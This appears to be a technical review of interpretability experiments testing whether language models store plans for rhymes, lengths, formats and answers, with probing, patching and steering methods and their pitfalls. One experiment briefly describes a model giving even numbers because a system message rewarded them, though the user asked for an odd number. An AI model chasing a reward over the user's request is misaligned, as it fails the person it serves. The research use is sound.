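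A stricter test would let the model choose the second topic, for example by asking for a paragraph about any animal and then one about a different animal. Researchers would transplant the hidden states at the paragraph break into another context and check whether the model then writes about the same animal as the original run's second paragraph. As a baseline, they would count how often that animal matches the second animal in other runs that began with the same first animal.

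### Sufficient in a new context, but perhaps unused in the old one

A successful transplant is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the model's own layers turn the state into text. It shows that the state is enough to produce the text in a context that contains no other information about it. But the model may not have relied on the state in the original run, where it could also attend to the prompt and everything it had written so far.

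In their work on rhyming couplets, Ma and Rui call a state "planning-compatible" if a probe can read the coming rhyme from it much better than from states at other positions. They call it a "causally active planning site" only if replacing it redirects the rhyme. Probes could read the rhyme from the line-break states of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but those states barely affected it. They might still evoke the rhyme in a blank context, where no rhyme word competes with them. Even in models where steering at the line break works, Maar and colleagues suspect that some information flows directly from the last word of the first line to later tokens. To test whether a model relies on a state, researchers have to edit the state in its own context, for instance by patching between matched prompts.

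The transplanted run may also compute the text itself. Suppose a prompt asks whether to travel by train or bus, and the state from the end of that prompt makes the model write "train" in an unrelated context. The state may contain that choice, or it may contain only the information that the luggage is heavy and there is no direct bus, from which the new run reaches the same answer. Transplanting into a higher layer leaves fewer layers for this computation, but also fewer in which later tokens can read the state.

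A failed transplant is also ambiguous, because the state might encode something like "now write about the second topic in the prompt", which the model can't use without the original prompt. The conference paragraph with blanks for its date and location would fit this explanation if the model normally takes such details from the prompt.

To test length or format, researchers could take requests on the same topic that led to short and long answers, or to lists and paragraphs, and transplant the hidden state at the end of each prompt into a context that contains no request. If the new texts differ in the same way as the original answers, the state carries that property into the new context. The original prompts must not specify the length or format, because the transplant may then carry over only the instruction.

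### Describing a state in words, then editing the words

Vitenko's vector against rechecking came from a natural language autoencoder, a method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed at Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). It uses two models: the verbalizer describes a hidden state in words, and the reconstructor rebuilds the state from that description. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt state is close to the original. In three Claude models, the rebuilt states captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation among the originals.

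A false description can still allow a good reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify a state while misdescribing what the state does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the descriptions contained many false claims about the source text, although broad themes were more reliable than specific details.

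The verbalizer's descriptions of coming text need particular caution because some of them may be its own guesses. At the start of its training, Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and described the features that a model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from hidden states, so it has practice in describing what to expect next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer more than the state encodes.

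Some evidence suggests that the descriptions reflect the text that comes next. Vitenko found the word "Wait" in 43.6 per cent of descriptions of paragraph breaks that came before a "Wait", and in 1.7 per cent of those that came before paragraphs without a marker of doubt. However, his reconstructions were much poorer on reasoning than on web text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit, and the model usually ended the second line with that word. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt a state from each version and used the difference as a steering vector:

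h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = reconstruction(edited) − reconstruction(original)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the edit only at the line break, in one layer. At strengths of 0.5 and above, where the edit was at least half as long as the state itself, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. They reported a success rate of roughly 50 per cent, and some completions were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

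Replacing the whole state with the one rebuilt from the edited description did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same replacement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where earlier researchers had located the rhyme plan, consistently produced "mouse". The difference may come from the layer, from a plan spread over several tokens, or from imperfect reconstruction.

The edit clearly influences the coming word, but the model broke the rhyme scheme to write "mouse", which does not rhyme with "grab it". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a vector that merely promotes the word "mouse" could have the same effect.

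A second experiment avoids this problem because the edit does not name the desired output. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system message showed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the system message. Adding the resulting vector at that token made odd answers more common, and worked better than adding a random vector. However, the model's original tendency to give even numbers was fragile and did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

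Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures what the model believes about the reward before it chooses a number. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. On either reading, the edited state is an input to the choice. The original descriptions mentioned both odd and even answers without indicating which the model would choose, so the experiment does not test whether the model had already planned its answer.

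## Finding where a plan is held and whether it is recomputed

A model completing a rhyming couplet might use one of three kinds of plan. With a *stored* plan, the model chooses a rhyme at the end of the first line and keeps it in the hidden state there for later tokens to read. With a *recomputed* plan, it chooses nothing in advance and works out a rhyme from the first line when it needs one. With an *updated* plan, it starts with a rhyme and revises it as the second line develops. The same possibilities exist for a length, a format or an answer. The distinction matters for testing because an edit at the end of the prompt can have a lasting effect only if later tokens read the edited state.

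### What each possibility predicts

While it generates, a transformer caches vectors from every earlier token and layer so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. Whatever the model worked out at the end of the prompt therefore stays available until the response ends. But a cached state can go unused, because attention heads give many earlier tokens almost no weight. A model that recomputes its plan also uses the cache. For example, to find a rhyme for "fright" eight tokens later, it reads the cached states of "fright" itself. The cache shows only which states are available to later tokens, so researchers have to edit it to learn which ones the model uses.

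In the table below, the source word is the word in the prompt that determines the property, such as "fright" for a rhyme or "briefly" for a length.

| Plan | Edit the prompt-end state once | Edit the states at some later tokens | Edit the source word |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stored** | The rest of the response follows the edit | Only the text near those tokens changes | The response follows only if the edit comes before the model copies the information to the prompt end |
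| **Recomputed** | No lasting change | Only the text near those tokens changes | The response follows |
| **Updated** | The response follows at first, but the effect may fade | The change carries over to the text that comes after | The effect may fade as new text accumulates |

Here, "before" means at an earlier layer. If attention copies the rhyme from the source word to the end of the prompt at layer 30, editing the source word at layer 40 is too late to change the copy. Researchers can therefore find where the copying happens by editing one layer at a time. A real model may combine these arrangements, such as by storing a rhyme and still checking it against the source word.

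### "Rabbit" and "habit"

Couplets suit these tests because the source word and the place where the rhyme must appear are both known. The line break after the first line corresponds to the prompt-end position.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the carrot couplet that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku could continue with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". As Maar and colleagues recount, Lindsey and colleagues found components of the hidden state at the line break that seemed to represent "rabbit". Suppressing these components made Haiku end the line with other rhyming words much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected a direction for "green", Haiku wrote "green" even though it doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

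The switch to "habit" is the more informative result. "Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", so the components must have affected which rhyming word Haiku chose, not only the sound it aimed for. The words before the rhyme also changed from "like a starving", which fits "rabbit" but not "habit". This suggests that Haiku planned backward from a stored word. The "green" result is weaker evidence because, as with "mouse" in the previous section, the vector may simply make that word more likely.

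Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from one closed model, and that outsiders cannot reproduce them. They also note that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse the last word of the first line. Haiku may therefore get the rhyme from "grab it" as well as from the line break.

### The handoff in Gemma-3-27B

Ma and Rui compared the two positions directly in open models. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and let each model write new ones. They then trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the hidden state at a single position.

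In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, probes predicted the rhyme much better from the line break than from the tokens after it, although those tokens are closer to the rhyme. This counts somewhat against an updated plan, because if a model carried its rhyme forward from token to token, probes should be able to read it along the way. The line break's advantage over the next token grew with model size. In Gemma-3 it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion, and the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models showed no clear advantage.

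The patching experiments used five pairs of couplets whose first lines differ only in the last word. In one pair, the first lines end in "silent doom" and "silent dread", and both prompts continue with "when suddenly they". After a successful patch at the last word, a model given the "doom" version wrote "heard a creaking bed", which rhymes with "dread". Since the prompt supplies the opening words of the second line, a patch can't work by changing those words.

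In tests that patched one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the last word was highly effective in the early layers. Around layer 30 its effect dropped sharply, while the effect of patching the line break rose to a peak at layer 33, where 63 per cent of completions used the new rhyme (95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 78). Ma and Rui call this a representational handoff. By the middle layers the rhyme is already represented at the line break, and the model mainly uses that representation when it processes later tokens.

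Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B showed no handoff at any layer, which matches the all-layer results given at the start. They kept reading the rhyme word itself. Smaller models did the same when Ma and Rui patched all layers at once. In the 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 models, replacing the states at the last word changed the rhyme in 78 and 90 per cent of completions respectively, while replacing those at the line break never did. Gemma splits a comma and a line break into two tokens, while Qwen and Llama merge them. This difference alone cannot explain the handoff, because the smaller Gemmas also split them and show no handoff.

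Patching all layers at any single supplied word in the second line had no effect in any model. So none of those words held a copy of the plan that could redirect the rhyme on its own, which is further evidence against an updated plan.

### Five heads that carry the rhyme

To find out how information about the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui ranked attention heads by how much attention they pay to the last word from the line break. The top three put 95 to 99 per cent of their attention on that word. Patching these three heads' outputs at the line break had almost no effect, but patching the top five changed the rhyme in 46 per cent of completions.

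These outputs could also contain differences that arrived by other routes, so Ma and Rui isolated the route from the last word in two steps:

1. They ran the original couplet with only the last word's state replaced, and recorded what each head then added at the line break.
2. They ran the original couplet again without that replacement, and substituted only the recorded outputs of the chosen heads.

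Patching the same five heads, all in layers 28 and 30, led 57 per cent of completions to take the new rhyme. This is about 90 per cent of the 63 per cent that Ma and Rui got by replacing the whole state at the best layer. Patching random sets of heads, or the multi-layer perceptrons at the line break, had no effect. The 90 per cent figure is imprecise, because it comes from five pairs of couplets and its confidence interval extends above 100 per cent.

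Ma and Rui also replaced a state with zeros or with one from a sentence about the weather, and neither produced the new rhyme. They report these controls only for the last word, although their main claim concerns the line break. This is a minor weakness, since merely damaging the state at the line break is unlikely to produce one particular rhyme 63 per cent of the time. The handoff also appeared in a separate experiment, in which steering the line break between layers 30 and 40 produced the intended rhyme in 85 to 95 per cent of completions.

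The handoff is good evidence that Gemma-3-27B can use rhyme information stored at the line break, but it does not show that the model has chosen a word by then. The five heads copy information from "dread", so the line break may hold only the sound of "dread", which the model uses at later tokens to work out "bed". In that case, the model would store the rhyme constraint and recompute the ending. An edit like the one from "rabbit" to "habit", which changes the word but keeps the rhyme, would help distinguish these possibilities.

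### Two places that can each supply the rhyme

Maar and colleagues ran a similar comparison by steering. For each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in the sound of "night", they computed the average hidden state over 85 first lines. They then steered from one family towards another at a single token. Steering at the last word worked in all the models, usually in the lower layers. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the line break, since Qwen3-32B is larger than both and does not.

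They also blocked attention in Gemma 3 27B to see which position the rhyme depends on. The model rhymed badly when they blocked attention to both the last word of the first line and the line break. When they blocked only one, it still rhymed and its second lines led up to the rhyme well, though not as well as with no blocking. The line break can only get the rhyme by attending to the first line, so blocking the last word presumably left that attention intact and affected only the second line.

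Gemma 3 27B mostly follows the line break when the last word and the line break hold different rhymes, as in the patching experiment, but it can use either position when the other is unavailable. Someone who ablated only the line break might wrongly conclude that the model stores nothing there, because the model could still use the rhyme at the last word.

Maar and colleagues examined how Gemma 2 9B uses the plan at later tokens. They steered the line break and recorded the outputs of two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31. They then inserted those outputs into an unsteered run, at points where steering changes the wording. After the first line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the model is more likely to end the second line with "every trick", but steering makes "sun and rain" more likely. Inserting the two heads' outputs alone reproduced 89 per cent of this shift in the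 model's scores. Across four couplets, it reproduced 59 to 93 per cent, though in one the original wording remained more likely.

The two heads attend to the last word and the line break throughout the second line, but the information they bring in usually affects the next word only near the end of that line. Attention weights alone would therefore be misleading about when the model uses the rhyme.

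Steering towards a particular word was harder. When Maar and colleagues steered between "light" and "night", which rhyme, the probability of either word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. This fits the idea that these models represent the rhyme sound more strongly than a specific word at the line break. Claude 3.5 Haiku may represent specific words more strongly, but the published examples don't measure how often it does.

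### Fetching the rhyme near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters complete couplets. Their account helps explain why the line break matters so little in these models. Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the largest model completed the couplet with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of planning when it began the second line. Partway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry became active. These directed attention back to the end of the first line, where other features represented the sound of that ending. That information then moved into the second line and raised the score of "laid".

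The rhyme plan looks more recomputed than stored. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features for an approaching line end by five, starting after the third token of the second line. All but the smallest model then rhymed more than two words too early, and some lines rhymed repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Multiplying the features by −5 made most rhymes disappear. When a model retrieves the rhyme therefore depends on how near the line end appears to be.

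Hanna and Ameisen next changed the rhyme sound at the end of the first line by suppressing its features and boosting those from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models rhymed with the new sound about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of around 60 per cent. This is moderate evidence that the models plan ahead.

The evidence for backward planning was much weaker. Hanna and Ameisen took second lines written with and without steering, removed the last word from each, and had the steered model fill it in. The new rhyme was about equally likely in both cases, so the wording of the steered lines didn't seem to lead up to it. Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about the same model family, Qwen3. All 23 of their models, including those from Qwen3, passed the deletion test described earlier, which removes the first line as well as the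 last word.

The tests differ enough that both results could be right. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, steering already pushes the model towards the new rhyme, so the wording may add little. Deleting the first line makes the wording matter more, but the result can also reflect a shared topic, since a second line about stars may lead to "night" or "bright" without any plan. Even a real effect of the wording could come from the last few words before the rhyme, after the model has retrieved the rhyme word.

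Hanna and Ameisen found signs of such short-range preparation. Some couplets had a feature for one specific word, such as "night", that was active shortly before the word appeared, so the plan covered a phrase rather than a whole line. When they added these features to the opening sentences of 100 children's stories, where no rhyme was required, the models often wrote the target word. The larger models also adapted the words before it, producing phrases such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". The effect depended heavily on steering strength, and few couplets contained such features.

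### An animal in the next sentence

Hanna and Ameisen also edited the prompt-end state in one task closer to an ordinary response. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. In Llama-3-8B, a probe at the last token of the prompt predicted which of the four most common animals would appear, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at most layers (1 is perfect).

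They then replaced the states at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model wrote the donor prompt's animal in under 10 per cent of cases, and in most cases it kept its original one. Because the edit covered every layer, choosing the wrong layer doesn't explain the failure. The models probably worked out the animal from the story's first sentence, or settled on it only after they began to write. One continuation introduced "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives would suit many animals.

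### One estimate of length or a new one at every token

For length there is no single place where the property has to appear, so researchers can't run the couplet test in the same form. Merzouk and colleagues instead compared two ways of predicting how many tokens remain. One probe estimates the total length T̂ from the prompt-end state. After t tokens, the estimate of the remaining length is

r̂ = max(T̂ − t, 0)

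This countdown never uses a hidden state from the response. The other probe makes a new estimate from the hidden states at every token. If the prompt-end estimate contained everything the model represents about length, the per-token probe should do no better.

They tested 20 combinations of model and dataset. The per-token probe was better by more than one token in 13, the countdown was better in 5, and the two methods were within a token of each other in 2. The table gives the average error in tokens for four of these combinations.

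| Model and task | Always guessing the median | Countdown | Estimate at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple-choice questions with reasoning | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B, the same multiple-choice questions | 184.8 | 127.2 | 133.5 |
| Mistral-7B, counting up from 0 to a given number | 197.5 | 137.8 | 69.5 |

The 13 wins show that hidden states during the response often contain information that the countdown lacks. Either an updated plan or a recomputed one would produce this result. An estimate made at the end of the prompt can't predict how repeated answers to the same prompt differ in length. Once a model has written two steps of a solution, the text gives a better idea of what remains. In the counting task, a model that has reached 40 on the way to 120 could calculate the remaining length from those two numbers without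 having stored an estimate.

The countdown also has an advantage because it receives the exact number of tokens written so far, while the per-token probe has to get any such information from the hidden states. The probe's five losses therefore don't show that the models stored a length at the end of the prompt and left it unchanged.

Even the prompt-end estimate may reflect features of the request more than a decision about length. On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, its average error was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for guessing the median. A simple model that used only the prompt's length and vocabulary achieved about half that improvement.

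### The jump at "Wait"

Unlike a countdown, the per-token estimate of remaining length can rise when the answer turns out to need more work. Merzouk and colleagues looked for such rises in Qwen3-4B's solutions to GSM8K problems, where the word "Wait" occurred 55 times. The estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens at "Wait", but fell by an average of 0.7 at other tokens matched for position in the answer and for the probe's accuracy on that answer.

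In one solution, the probe's estimate of the tokens remaining rose from 71 to 277 when the model wrote "Wait". The change was in the right direction but far too small, since about 800 tokens remained. Merzouk and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the result, but all 55 cases came from solutions on which the probe was less accurate than usual.

The jump could mean that the model updates its estimate when it detects a mistake, or that the probe has learned to add about 70 tokens whenever it detects the word "Wait". The comparison with matched tokens doesn't rule out the second explanation, because those tokens were not "Wait", which often comes before a long stretch of text in the training data. The estimate also stayed high for several tokens afterwards. A response to the current word alone would not explain this, but attention can still carry information about "Wait" to those later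 tokens.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by inserting "Wait" into correct solutions and replacing it with a neutral word in solutions that contain a mistake. If the estimate rises equally wherever "Wait" appears, the word causes the jump. If the estimate also rises at the neutral word when the model is about to correct itself, the states must contain more specific information about the work ahead.

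A patch could test whether the length estimate depends on the model's state at the end of the prompt. Researchers would replace that state with one from a request that usually gets a longer answer, then have the model process the original response. The text would be the same with and without the patch, so any difference in the later estimates would have to come from the patched state. A difference that lasted through the response would suggest that the model stores the estimate, and one that shrank would suggest that it updates the estimate. If the patch never changed the estimates, the model probably recomputes them from the text. Researchers would still need to let the model continue writing to learn whether the estimate affects when it stops.

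### Why a state may contain what a later token needs

The rhyme can be read at Qwen3-32B's line break but has almost no effect there. Pre-caching and breadcrumbs, introduced at the start as explanations for information about later tokens, suggest different reasons why the model computes it. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* distinguishes between the two by changing how a model learns.

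Ordinary training adjusts the computation at each position to improve predictions there and at every later position. If θᵢ stands for the parameters as used at position i, and ℓⱼ for the prediction error at position j, the total training signal is

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The researchers removed every term in which j is greater than i, so that training no longer rewards computing something at one position that is useful only at a later one. They call this myopic training. If the resulting model predicts much worse than an ordinary one, the ordinary model must benefit from pre-caching, but if it predicts about as well, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary model's performance.

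The first experiment used a task in which preparing ahead helps. A small transformer reads a series of random numbers and usually has to return the current one, but occasionally has to return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, so it helps to compute each one when its number arrives, even though the current answer doesn't use it. With the sum required at 1 per cent of positions, about 90 per cent of the sines would never be needed (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). The ordinary model still learned to prepare them, and its error, relative to how often the sum is required, was 0.096. The myopic model's error was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

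On ordinary text, myopic training reduced GPT-2's performance only slightly, but the reduction was not negligible for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Both models are much smaller than Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, so these results don't show which explanation applies to the larger models.

The handoff in Gemma-3-27B looks like pre-caching, because later tokens use the rhyme held at the line break, while the next word rarely depends on it. In Qwen3-32B, the rhyme may be a breadcrumb or a result of the circuit sharing that Rofin and colleagues describe. Editing can't settle this, because it shows what the finished model uses, not why training produced it. A breadcrumb can also become part of a plan if later tokens come to rely on it.

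Language models may have little to store about exact upcoming words in ordinary prose. Ma and Rui trained probes on general text for comparison, and these did no better at eight tokens ahead than guessing from word frequencies. The probes did far better on couplets, where the rhyme came eight tokens after the line break on average. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found a short planning horizon. The horizon may be longer for broad properties, since Merzouk and colleagues could estimate lengths hundreds of tokens ahead. But researchers testing a length or format plan can't take the editing site from the couplet results, because the site differs between models even for rhymes.

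## Checking that the edit changed the plan and not only the output

Suppose researchers add a vector to the hidden state at the end of a travel prompt, and the model's verdict changes from "train" to "bus". The edit may have changed a choice the model was about to use, or it may only have made the word "bus" more likely, as could have happened with "heart" and "mouse" in earlier experiments. Both would produce the same verdict, so researchers need a test that distinguishes them.

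### Editing a state that the model computes from

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve built a task that allows such a test. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Every move changes the state by a fixed rule, so the researchers knew the correct next state for any state and move. They then changed the model's hidden state at the token where it had just written part of the current state, but left the written token unchanged.

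In a made-up example, a prompt lists instructions for putting coins into a jar and taking them out, and the model writes the number of coins after each instruction. It has just written "4", and the next instruction is to add 2. Researchers change the hidden state at the "4" so that it represents 7. The model will write "9" if it computes from the edited state, and "6" if the edit has no effect.

In the experiment, the next state followed from the edited one in 80 per cent of cases under one set of rules and 91 per cent under another. With control edits in random or orthogonal directions, it did so in only about 2 per cent.

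Writing "9" doesn't prove that the model used the number 7, because the edit might have directly made "9" more likely. The researchers therefore ran a move-swap test, which keeps the edit but changes the next move. In the coin example, the new instruction might be to double the number, so a model using the 7 should write "14". The real model favoured the result that fitted the actual move over the one that fitted the other move, by 57 percentage points under the first set of rules and 68 under the second.

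Because the prompt lists all the moves in advance, a hidden state may already contain the next result as well as the current one. The conflicting-continuation test checks which of the two the model uses. Suppose that in another run the jar really holds 7 coins and the next instruction is to remove 5, so the model next writes "2". Researchers copy the state at that "7" into the run where the next instruction is to add 2. If the model then writes "9", it has used the count, but if it writes "2", it has copied the result prepared in the other run. The real model followed the current move in 80 and 90 per cent of cases, and the copied continuation in the rest.

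The researchers made the same edit in the original model, a version trained to give only the final state, and the model trained to write every state. A probe could read the edited property perfectly in all three, since it was the token at that position. But only the model trained to write every state used the edited value, while the other two stayed at chance.

When the trained model wrote its own series of states, the final answer still followed the edit in 72 and 85 per cent of the runs that were correct up to that point. A Mistral model with the same training also passed the main tests. This is an example of a successful edit to a stored value, but the researchers had trained the models to write that value down and compute from it. A model without that training may not store a length or an answer in a form that is so easy to edit.

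### Steering that does not recreate the model's own state

Shih and colleagues also steered the trained Qwen model with a function vector, a steering vector made from the average outputs of a few influential attention heads. Under the first set of rules, it produced the intended next state in 64 per cent of new cases, not far below the direct edit's 80 per cent. But only 6 to 13 per cent of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 directions that the direct edit used. Someone who looked only at the output could have mistaken one edit for the other.

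They next tested function vectors on two ordinary language tasks. Qwen2.5-7B had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten examples. In a second version, they shuffled the answers, so that "dog" might go with "gato". They then edited the last token of the shuffled prompt to make the model give the right answer.

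The table shows how far each edit shifted the model's preference towards the right answer, as a percentage of the shift in the first row.

| Edit at the last token of the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the states from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one | 100 | 100 |
| Copy the state at the chosen layer only | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Add the steering vector at its usual strength | 54 | 82 |
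| Add the vector, scaled to the natural difference between the two prompts | 0.7 | 1.7 |

At their usual strength, the vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They changed the answer without recreating the state that the correct prompt produces at that token and layer.

The difference between the first two rows is limited evidence of where the model holds the task. The edit in the first row includes the last layer, whose state determines the next token, so it was almost certain to succeed. The edit in the second row leaves the shuffled examples at the earlier tokens, where later layers can read them again. Information about the task may therefore be at those tokens, or spread over several layers.

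The experiment also covers only one task, one kind of vector, and one layer per model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there. It doesn't show how often vectors for length or format work this way.

Another useful test for any steering experiment is to add the vector at its usual layer and subtract it at a later one. If the layers in between have turned the edit into a separate representation of the task, its effect should survive the subtraction. When the researchers tried this, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they delayed the subtraction until about layer 22 of 28 in Qwen, or layer 18 of 32 in Llama. By then, unrelated vectors of the same size could also change the answer, so there was no sign that either model had stored the task early on.

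### Pathways that the model does not normally use

An edit can also mislead when it is no larger than a natural difference. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen with subspace patching, which copies only the part of a donor state that lies along chosen directions.

Their smallest example is a network that turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second number plus the third, so the output always equals the input. The first number does not affect the output. The second could, but it is always zero in ordinary runs.

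Suppose we edit a run with input 1 by replacing the part of its hidden state along (1, 1, 0) with the same part from a run with input 5. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in an ordinary run with input 5. The direction therefore seems to carry the input, but the output of ordinary runs depends only on the third number, which the edit did not change. Checking the size of the edit would not reveal the problem, because the edit is only half as long as the difference between the two ordinary states.

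Makelov and colleagues report a similar case in GPT-2. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. They trained a direction in one multi-layer perceptron to make the model act as if the two names had swapped places. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by 47 per cent, but replacing the perceptron's entire activation slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, the reduction shrank to 13.5 per cent. They conclude that the patch mostly worked through a normally inactive pathway.

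In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute both the test and the evidence. They apply the removal test to the third number in the small network, which everyone agrees carries the input. Removing the unreadable part of that direction leaves only 20 per cent of the effect, so the test rejects a sound explanation.

This result holds only if the shortened direction isn't rescaled. Wu and colleagues expect that rescaling it would strengthen their point, but patching along the rescaled direction gives an output of 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 when treated this way, because removing the unreadable part turns both into the same direction. In the small network, the test therefore gives the same result for a sound direction and a misleading one, which supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the test for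 a different reason.

Wu and colleagues object to the GPT-2 evidence because the patch made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a shift still matters, because several components can contribute to one answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a separate experiment on factual recall, in which the direction came from a single pair of facts. It may simply produce the answer it was trained to produce.

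The disagreement is partly about what an intervention is for. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure", since the network can respond in that way. The question for a response plan is narrower, namely whether the model relies on the plan in unedited runs. The model does not rely on an inactive pathway in those runs, even though an edit can make the model use it.

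*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a hidden pathway as any part of a network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under an intervention. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers knew which successful edits depended on them. On a task with gendered pronouns, edits that depended on the planted pathways tended to leave the hidden state closer to its natural neighbours than other successful edits did. Closeness to natural states therefore does not prove that an edit works through the model's normal mechanism.

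Liu and Chen instead propose checking the neurons downstream of the edit. They limit each later neuron to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same output, then measure how much of the edit's effect disappears. This method scored 0.82 to 1.00 at identifying the misleading edits, where 0.5 is chance, when a planted pathway pushed neurons out of that range. When every neuron stayed within its range, the scores in the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.

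In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits depended on out-of-range activity. On one grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did, but Liu and Chen found those edits with a search designed to avoid the model's main direction for the task. The problem therefore seems uncommon with ordinary edits, though the test may miss pathways that stay within natural ranges.

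Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare patching a trained direction with patching the whole state at the same layer and position. In six small models, patching the direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and position in the sentence. This can happen because the rest of the state may push the output the other way, and training that rewards a large effect favours directions that leave out this opposing part. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole-state patch, most of the excess disappeared.

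If a trained direction has a larger effect than the whole-state patch, that does not by itself prove that a hidden pathway is involved. It is more worrying when the whole-state patch has no effect at all, as Tanyel and Ayvaz found at 4,300 places where the trained direction still worked. Differences of means, which most of the length and format experiments use, had nearly the same effect as the whole-state patch. But the comparison covered only patches, not the effect of multiplying such a vector by 10 and adding it at every token.

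### Three checks for a response plan

The following checks cover different ways in which an edit can mislead:

1. **A natural-scale edit.** Replace the whole state at the chosen place with one from a matched prompt that led to the other outcome. Then patch only the part along the proposed direction. If the direction changes the response but the whole state does not, the effect is not evidence that the model uses that place.
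2. **An ablation in otherwise unedited runs.** Remove the proposed plan and see whether the model loses control of the feature, compared with removing a control direction.
3. **A consequence that only a real plan would have.** Find something else in the response that should change with the plan, and that the edit could not produce just by promoting a word or ending the text.

Researchers also need to compare ablating a direction with ablating the whole state. In the network with three numbers, removing the variation along the misleading direction makes the output equal the average input every time. This happens because the removal pushes the inactive second number away from zero, but it makes the network appear to rely on that direction. Setting the first two numbers to their averages instead leaves the output correct. For a response plan, researchers can replace the whole state at the chosen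 place with its average over matched prompts.

For example, the third check might use a request for advice on sleeping better, to which the model would normally respond with "Here are five tips" and five items. Researchers would replace the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with one from a request about houseplants that led to three tips. If that state holds a plan for the number of items, the model should announce three tips and then list three.

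If the model introduces three tips but lists five, the edit has probably changed only a word. If it introduces three and lists three, it may have stopped there because the number was already in its introduction. The researchers can rule this out by starting every response with "Here are some tips:" and checking whether the list still stops at three. The tips should also still be about sleep. If they aren't, the edit has carried over more than a number.

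Following the move-swap test, the researchers can also make the same edit but ask for a countdown, with the tips numbered in reverse. The model has to write the total first, so the list should start at 3 if the edit changed the plan. An edit that only makes lists end after the third item would leave the countdown starting at 5. An edit that only makes "three" more likely could change the start of the countdown, but it would not make an ordinary list with a neutral introduction stop after three tips.

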